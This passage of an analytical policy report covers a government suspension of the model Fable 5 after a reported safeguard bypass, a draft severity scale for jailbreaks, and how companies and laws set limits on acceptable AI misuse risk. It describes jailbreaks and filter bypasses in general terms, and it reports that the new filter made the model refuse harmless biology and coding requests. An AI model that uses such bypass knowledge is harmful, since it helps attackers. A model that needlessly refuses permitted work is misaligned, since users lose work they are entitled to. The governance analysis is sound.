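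That supports Anthropic's general claim about its safeguards but has little bearing on the dispute. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after the repair, using what it called a basic set of attacks, and looked for universal jailbreaks rather than narrow ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also passed FAR.AI's test, yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got that model to help with cyberattacks.

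The most important claim, that weaker models could do the same things, rests on Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government but does not say that either endorsed the comparison.

### The settlement

Anthropic trained a new filter to block Amazon's method. It reports that the filter blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, and that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters because someone who keeps rephrasing a request may eventually get past even a 99% filter. The 99% figure applies to one known method and doesn't show how the filter would perform against a variation.

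When the filter blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code, so by its account the repair removed very little that an attacker could use. The repair would have achieved more if the method also worked on harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find, and the public evidence doesn't rule that out.

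The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but did not say how many more. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the return, some users complained that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions and restricting more coding tasks.

Anthropic also committed to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help test them. It promised to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, share its fixes for testing, and provide computing power for joint research. It opened a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

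These commitments should help the government learn about the next bypass sooner. They don't specify what kind of bypass would lead to another suspension, and Lutnick had written on 26 June that he could reconsider the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's proposed remedy for this uncertainty was a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft that Anthropic published in July covers only cybersecurity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores add up to a level:

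- *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- *Breadth* measures how many kinds of target or attack it works for.
- *Ease of weaponization* measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker could obtain it.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest level whatever its other scores. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for instance if no repair is likely soon, but cannot lower. Anthropic wants the level to determine how urgently a developer responds. It has described the response only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to banks or power grids. In those cases it would begin deploying preliminary countermeasures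 as soon as it confirmed the severity.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass provided no capability gain and would rate CJS-0. Anthropic, whose model the government had just restricted, would then have helped write a scale that gives almost no weight to the cause of the restriction. This conflict of interest is a good reason for others to check the scale, but it doesn't make the principle wrong. The scale would also have narrowed the dispute to whether weaker models could do the same thing, which outside testers could have checked.

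Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) says the scale is explicitly modelled on CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. The main difference is that a jailbreak's rating can fall over time. Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 in software used worldwide, has a base CVSS score of 10 out of 10, which doesn't fall as the flaw becomes better known. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak rates zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. Lowering ratings in this way keeps attention on new dangers, but it also lets the standard loosen as other companies release more capable models.

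CVSS scores are easier to reproduce than scores on the jailbreak scale, because a tester can examine a particular version of a program. A model may answer the same request differently each time, and measuring capability gain requires testing other models too. Like CVSS, the jailbreak scale leaves out how many people are attempting attacks.

Nobody has adopted Anthropic's draft as a common standard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the first version of a very similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes scores from zero to three on each of four factors, which are nearly the same as those in Anthropic's draft. Adding the scores would give six points to both a devastating jailbreak that is very hard to find and use (3 + 3 + 0 + 0) and a mild one that is fairly easy to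 find and use (1 + 1 + 2 + 2). The Forum reduces this problem by using the capability gain score to limit how high or low the final rating can go. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

### Recall and repair elsewhere

Aviation regulators also withdraw products before they have complete information. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until airlines had inspected them. The FAA did not approve the final inspection instructions until 24 January, so the grounding lasted about as long as the suspension of Fable 5. But the FAA publicly named the defect, the aircraft affected and what airlines had to do to fly them again, whereas Anthropic had to work out the equivalent in negotiations.

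An established procedure doesn't guarantee a good decision. After the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, the same regulator estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed its software. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and a second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first. Commerce acted before anyone had reported harm from Fable 5, which is an advantage of suspending first and investigating afterwards.

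Software companies rarely withdraw a product because of one flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, customers keep using the product while the vendor works to fix the flaw by a deadline. A deadline would have helped here by replacing a matter of opinion, whether Anthropic responded "seriously" to Amazon, with the factual question of whether it fixed a reported bypass by a set date.

The provider of a hosted model can also turn off only the dangerous part, which is harder to do with an aircraft. Anthropic could perhaps have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 for two weeks and left Fable 5 running for everything else. That would have blocked many legitimate requests, but far fewer than a complete suspension. The order didn't allow this option because it restricted who could use the model, regardless of what they used it for.

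### What a prior agreement would have needed

An agreement could have linked each kind of finding to a response. The entries in this table are invented:

| What testers find | What the developer does |
| --- | --- |
| A bypass gives no more help than weaker public models do | Repairs it within 30 days and keeps the model running |
| A narrow bypass gives help that other public models can't | Blocks that whole type of request within a day |
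| A universal jailbreak gives such help across many kinds of attack | Suspends the model for unvetted users until testers confirm a repair |

Amazon's bypass belongs in the first row if Anthropic's account is right, or in the second if the method also worked on harder flaws. Neither classification would have led to a suspension for everyone.

The parties would also have had to agree on the details beforehand, including a dated list of the "weaker public models", since otherwise the limit would move with every release. The agreement would need to specify who runs the comparison and how quickly, and require that the developer be given the evidence against its model. It would have to rely on controls the developer can apply, since a restriction on foreign users became a worldwide suspension only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Vetted defenders would need a way to keep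 their access.

Individual findings are also a poor measure of total risk. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the time it returned, but Anthropic thought it likely that people would eventually find some. The UK AI Security Institute had found one in every system covered by its 2025 trends report, so an agreement that allowed no universal jailbreaks could ban most leading models. A workable agreement might instead set a minimum for the time or money a skilled attacker needs to find one, with a higher minimum for models that can do more damage.

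Finally, the two sides would need a rule for handling disagreements about the facts. On 12 June the government had a report that worried it, and Anthropic was convinced it described nothing new. Testing other models on the same flaws might have taken only a few days. In the meantime, the agreement could have required Anthropic to block the disputed type of request.

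## Who decides how much AI misuse risk to accept

When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, it could not cite a published limit that the model had exceeded. Such a limit could be a capability threshold or a risk threshold. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as helping someone with an undergraduate degree make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given amount of harm, such as an added 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

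*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds. The main advantage of a capability threshold is that developers can test whether a model has reached it. But capability is only a rough guide to risk, which also depends on how many people want to attack and how well society is prepared. A company that looks only at capabilities may restrict a model even though other obstacles would have prevented the harm. It may also tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing.

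A risk threshold is defined in terms of harm, so a company can compare different dangers in the same units and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the risk is hard to estimate, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers. A company that has to stay below the threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

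Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Until risk estimates become more reliable, they think risk thresholds should inform these decisions but not determine them.

### From one kind of threshold to the other

Suppose, for example, that a regulator adopts the limit above, an added chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, and that analysts estimate 50 groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The analysts also estimate that a model scoring 60 on a test of laboratory planning would raise each group's chance to 1.1 in 10,000, and one scoring 80 would raise it to 2 in 10,000.

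The first model adds 0.0005 expected successes a year, half the limit. The second adds 0.005, five times the limit. The capability threshold should therefore be between 60 and 80, and a model that scores 80 needs safeguards that remove at least 80% of the added risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a three-way relationship, in which any two of the risk limit, the capability level and the required strength of the safeguards determine the third.

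The answer depends on the estimate that there are 50 groups. If there are only 5, the model that scores 80 needs no safeguards, but if there are 500, its safeguards have to remove 98% of the added risk. Nobody has counted these groups, and the estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten.

### Limits that researchers have proposed

Campos and colleagues work at SaferAI, which also produced the estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime. They want developers to state the risk they will accept as a probability and a severity over a given period. Where severity is hard to measure, a developer could instead describe a scenario and limit its probability. In their example, the chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure must be no more than 10% a year.

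They offer that figure as an illustration, and it would be a lenient limit. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years is 65%. The wording also doesn't specify whether the limit covers one model or all of them. If ten developers each had their own 10% limit, the chance would be 65% in a single year.

How strict a risk limit is depends on which hazards it covers. According to Koessler and colleagues, American regulators used to set separate limits for rocket launches of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. This allows about the same total risk, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

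Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed firmer numbers. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, consider a model intolerable if it does any of the following at any stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack:

- It raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
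- It raises the accuracy or completeness of the attacker's plan by at least 25 points out of 100.
- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to an expert's level, if that is a gain of at least 10 points.

They chose these levels to leave a margin before the danger becomes severe. For most other dangers, they describe the threshold in words. For example, a model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks if it has enough expertise and ingenuity to help create novel or highly sophisticated ones.

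The first of the three numbers is much too lenient for rare catastrophes. In the invented example of 1,000 attempts a year, a model without safeguards raised each attempt's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. This increase of 0.009 percentage points is far below 25, but it added 900,000 expected deaths a year when each success killed 10 million people. The other two tests might still catch such a model, because a plan can improve a lot while the attack remains very unlikely to succeed.

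Whether a model exceeds a risk limit can also depend on how well people do without AI. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of laboratory planning, AI models multiplied the odds of a workable procedure by 4.7. If 20% of people had succeeded without AI, 54% would succeed with it, and that 34-point rise would be well over a 25-point limit. If only 5% had succeeded without AI, the figure with it would be about 20%, a rise of about 15 points, which is under the limit.

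Raman and colleagues also want some thresholds to apply regardless of safeguards, because people can bypass or remove almost all of them. That is sensible for an open-weight model. For a hosted model, ignoring safeguards would leave out daily repair, which removed 93% of the added risk in the 500-hour project example, and give the developer less reason to improve them.

### What Anthropic promises

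Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company explains in the current version, 3.4, that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

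The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it separately commits to stay in line with them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

For known chemical and biological weapons, the policy's two columns are similar. Under the policy, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and does not define "strong" or "significantly". The policy does describe the attacker as a person or group with a basic technical background, much as a design basis threat describes the attacker for a nuclear plant.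 This avoids estimating how many such people there are.

Anthropic's own commitments differ more from its recommendations for the industry when it comes to new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It recommends that the industry make its models hard to jailbreak reliably, even for well-funded teams with expert staff. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it uses against known weapons, applied to a wider range of requests. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on them. It is unusual, and rather useful, for a company to publish how what it will do differs from what it thinks safety requires.

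Anthropic judges the remaining risk as a whole by whether the benefits to the world justify it, and explains its reasoning in regular Risk Reports. Like the pure cost-benefit analysis that British regulators rejected, this test sets no upper limit on risk.

In the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on a release. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the choice of reviewer (Anthropic 2026, log of changes). These new powers let the trust get a second opinion but do not let it block a release.

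Reactions to the rewrite were mixed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, recalls Anthropic employees saying that the earlier policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Even if that recollection is accurate, Anthropic was free to rewrite the commitment when it became inconvenient.

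### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase it highlights in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework does not state what probability of severe harm would be low enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, similarly argues that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance and so commit the company to little.

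An internal safety group at OpenAI advises on each decision, but the chief executive or their appointee decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision. If a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements under the conditions described earlier.

OpenAI has now used the top level of this framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra, and it confirmed the critical rating in September. The rating led to the restricted release described earlier, and OpenAI itself judged that the restrictions were tight enough. The company has since said that it will rewrite its safety rules, so parts of the 2025 framework may not last.

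Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels", at which, without further safeguards, a model could pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the framework does not define that phrase. Google's own governance committees approve releases. The February 2025 version of the framework added that Google's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

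All three companies therefore make some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do. This allows the same gradual drift as judging each open-weight release against the previous one.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who are also at SaferAI, graded the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores.

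| Company | Overall score | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | Below 10% |

Risk tolerance here means the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta did best because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI puts figures on the harm from misuse, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company stated how likely such an outcome could be before it would hold back a model, and none explained how it chose its tolerance. No company came close to setting a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

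A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Holding a young industry to the standards of an old one therefore explains only part of why the scores are low.

The scores have several weaknesses as a measure of safety. They depend on what a company has written, so one that openly accepted a large chance of disaster could do well on this criterion. SaferAI graded the companies against its own risk management framework, and it had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, partly because it covered more than the written frameworks. Anthropic's grade is for version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3 has replaced.

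Companies can also change their written commitments when it is convenient. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with cyber test results above those thresholds, then left them out of the final framework it published the following month.

### What the law requires

American rules for certifying airliners set a limit on risk, while the main laws on frontier AI require companies to state their own limit and keep to it.

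The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. Companies can show they comply by following a Code of Practice, completed in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must normally define measurable tiers for each risk, based at least on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the company's model has reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it may proceed only if it concludes that the risk is acceptable.

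The code also requires the company to include a safety margin for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do, and people who get around the safeguards. The company has to make the margin appropriate to the risk, but the code does not specify a size.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and demand that it restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission has not published a limit on acceptable risk, but its decisions could eventually amount to one if it rejects the reasoning of enough companies.

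The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9(5), which Koessler and colleagues cite, requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later. These duties apply from December 2027.

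California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

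These numbers determine which harms a large developer has to plan for, but they set no limit on how likely those harms may be. The definition also leaves out much misuse. A thousand separate attacks that did $10 million of damage each would not count, although they would cost $10 billion in total. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directed the model would not count either, however much it destroyed. The definition does avoid one form of baseline drift, because it excludes already public information only if that information is available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

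A large developer must publish a framework that describes its own thresholds and safeguards, and then follow it. A developer that promises very little therefore has few commitments it could violate. It may change the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to have these duties.

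New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, came closer to setting a limit. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, as British courts did with "reasonably practicable". Later amendments removed the prohibition and made the act, including its definition of catastrophic risk, similar to California's. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

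| Law | Harm it covers | Who first decides how much risk is acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Systemic risks, with no death toll specified | The company, with a safety margin |
| EU rule for high-risk systems | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | The provider |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The company |
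| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California's | The company |

Companies have responded by writing documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the standard it submits to regulators is largely one it wrote for itself. The laws still make broken promises punishable and let outsiders see when a company loosens its rules.

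### Whether regulators should choose the limit

Most of the people who would die in a biological attack are not the AI company's customers and have no say in its decisions. The company gets the revenue and can't lose more than it owns, even if the harm is much larger. Campos and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to do it. Anthropic itself thinks that third parties should decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties need to set the thresholds.

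The main objection to a numerical limit is that the science can't support one. In the example with an unknown number of groups, the same limit could require safeguards that remove 98% of the added risk or no safeguards at all. Estimates of biological risk without AI are hardly better. Raman and colleagues describe a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that a laboratory accident would cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Other experts disputed even that range.

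A precise limit could make such estimates look more solid than they are. A company could pick the assumptions that put its model just below the limit and present the result as a calculation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a related danger in AI safety cases. It argues that much of the work on them tries to show, at release, that testers found nothing dangerous, whereas safety engineers also expect evidence of careful decisions throughout development. A badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", an exercise that confirms what everyone already believed, as the Nimrod aircraft's did.

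This objection is a good argument against basing a release decision on a single calculated number. It is a much weaker argument against regulators choosing the limit, because choosing a limit is a different task from estimating a risk. Legislators can decide that a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a mass killing is too high without knowing anything about language models. Finding out whether a particular model exceeds that limit requires science, and the estimate is just as uncertain when the company chooses the limit.

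Established regulators haven't derived their limits from science alone either. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million years to one in 100 billion years, depending on the country and industry. Part of this 100,000-fold difference may come from what each limit covers, but much of it must reflect different views about how much risk people should have to accept, which is a political question. Britain's limit for large industrial accidents came from a decision by ministers about one group of plants.

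Deciding who has to prove what matters more when the risk is uncertain. Raman and colleagues describe two rules. A developer could have to show that its best estimate of the risk is below the limit, or that the upper end of the plausible range is. Suppose the limit were that a model must not double a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models would pass under the first rule but fail under the second. Raman and colleagues would treat a range that includes the limit as a reason to run a larger trial. Developers have an interest in the first rule, so they shouldn't be the ones to choose.

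A company may also set no limit because the science is weak. The AI company Cohere leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of its framework, partly because research on how likely AI is to contribute to such harm is immature. The lack of an estimate is not evidence that the risk is small. A company that states no limit still accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, and outsiders can't see how much.

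A better objection to relying on regulators is that they may lack the staff to check a company's estimates, in which case a legal limit would mostly reward whichever company writes the most persuasive document. Regulators can also act for political reasons or without explaining themselves, and the order against Fable 5 took effect without a public explanation. A regulator's decision has a claim to legitimacy when it follows a known procedure that the public can influence and a court can review, not merely because the regulator is part of a government.

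A national regulator also answers to only some of the people at risk. A pathogen made with an American model could kill people in Kenya, who do not vote in American elections. Raman and colleagues add that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe for a poorer one. An international limit would deal with this in principle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work out thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris. That summit took place in February 2025 without agreement on any thresholds.
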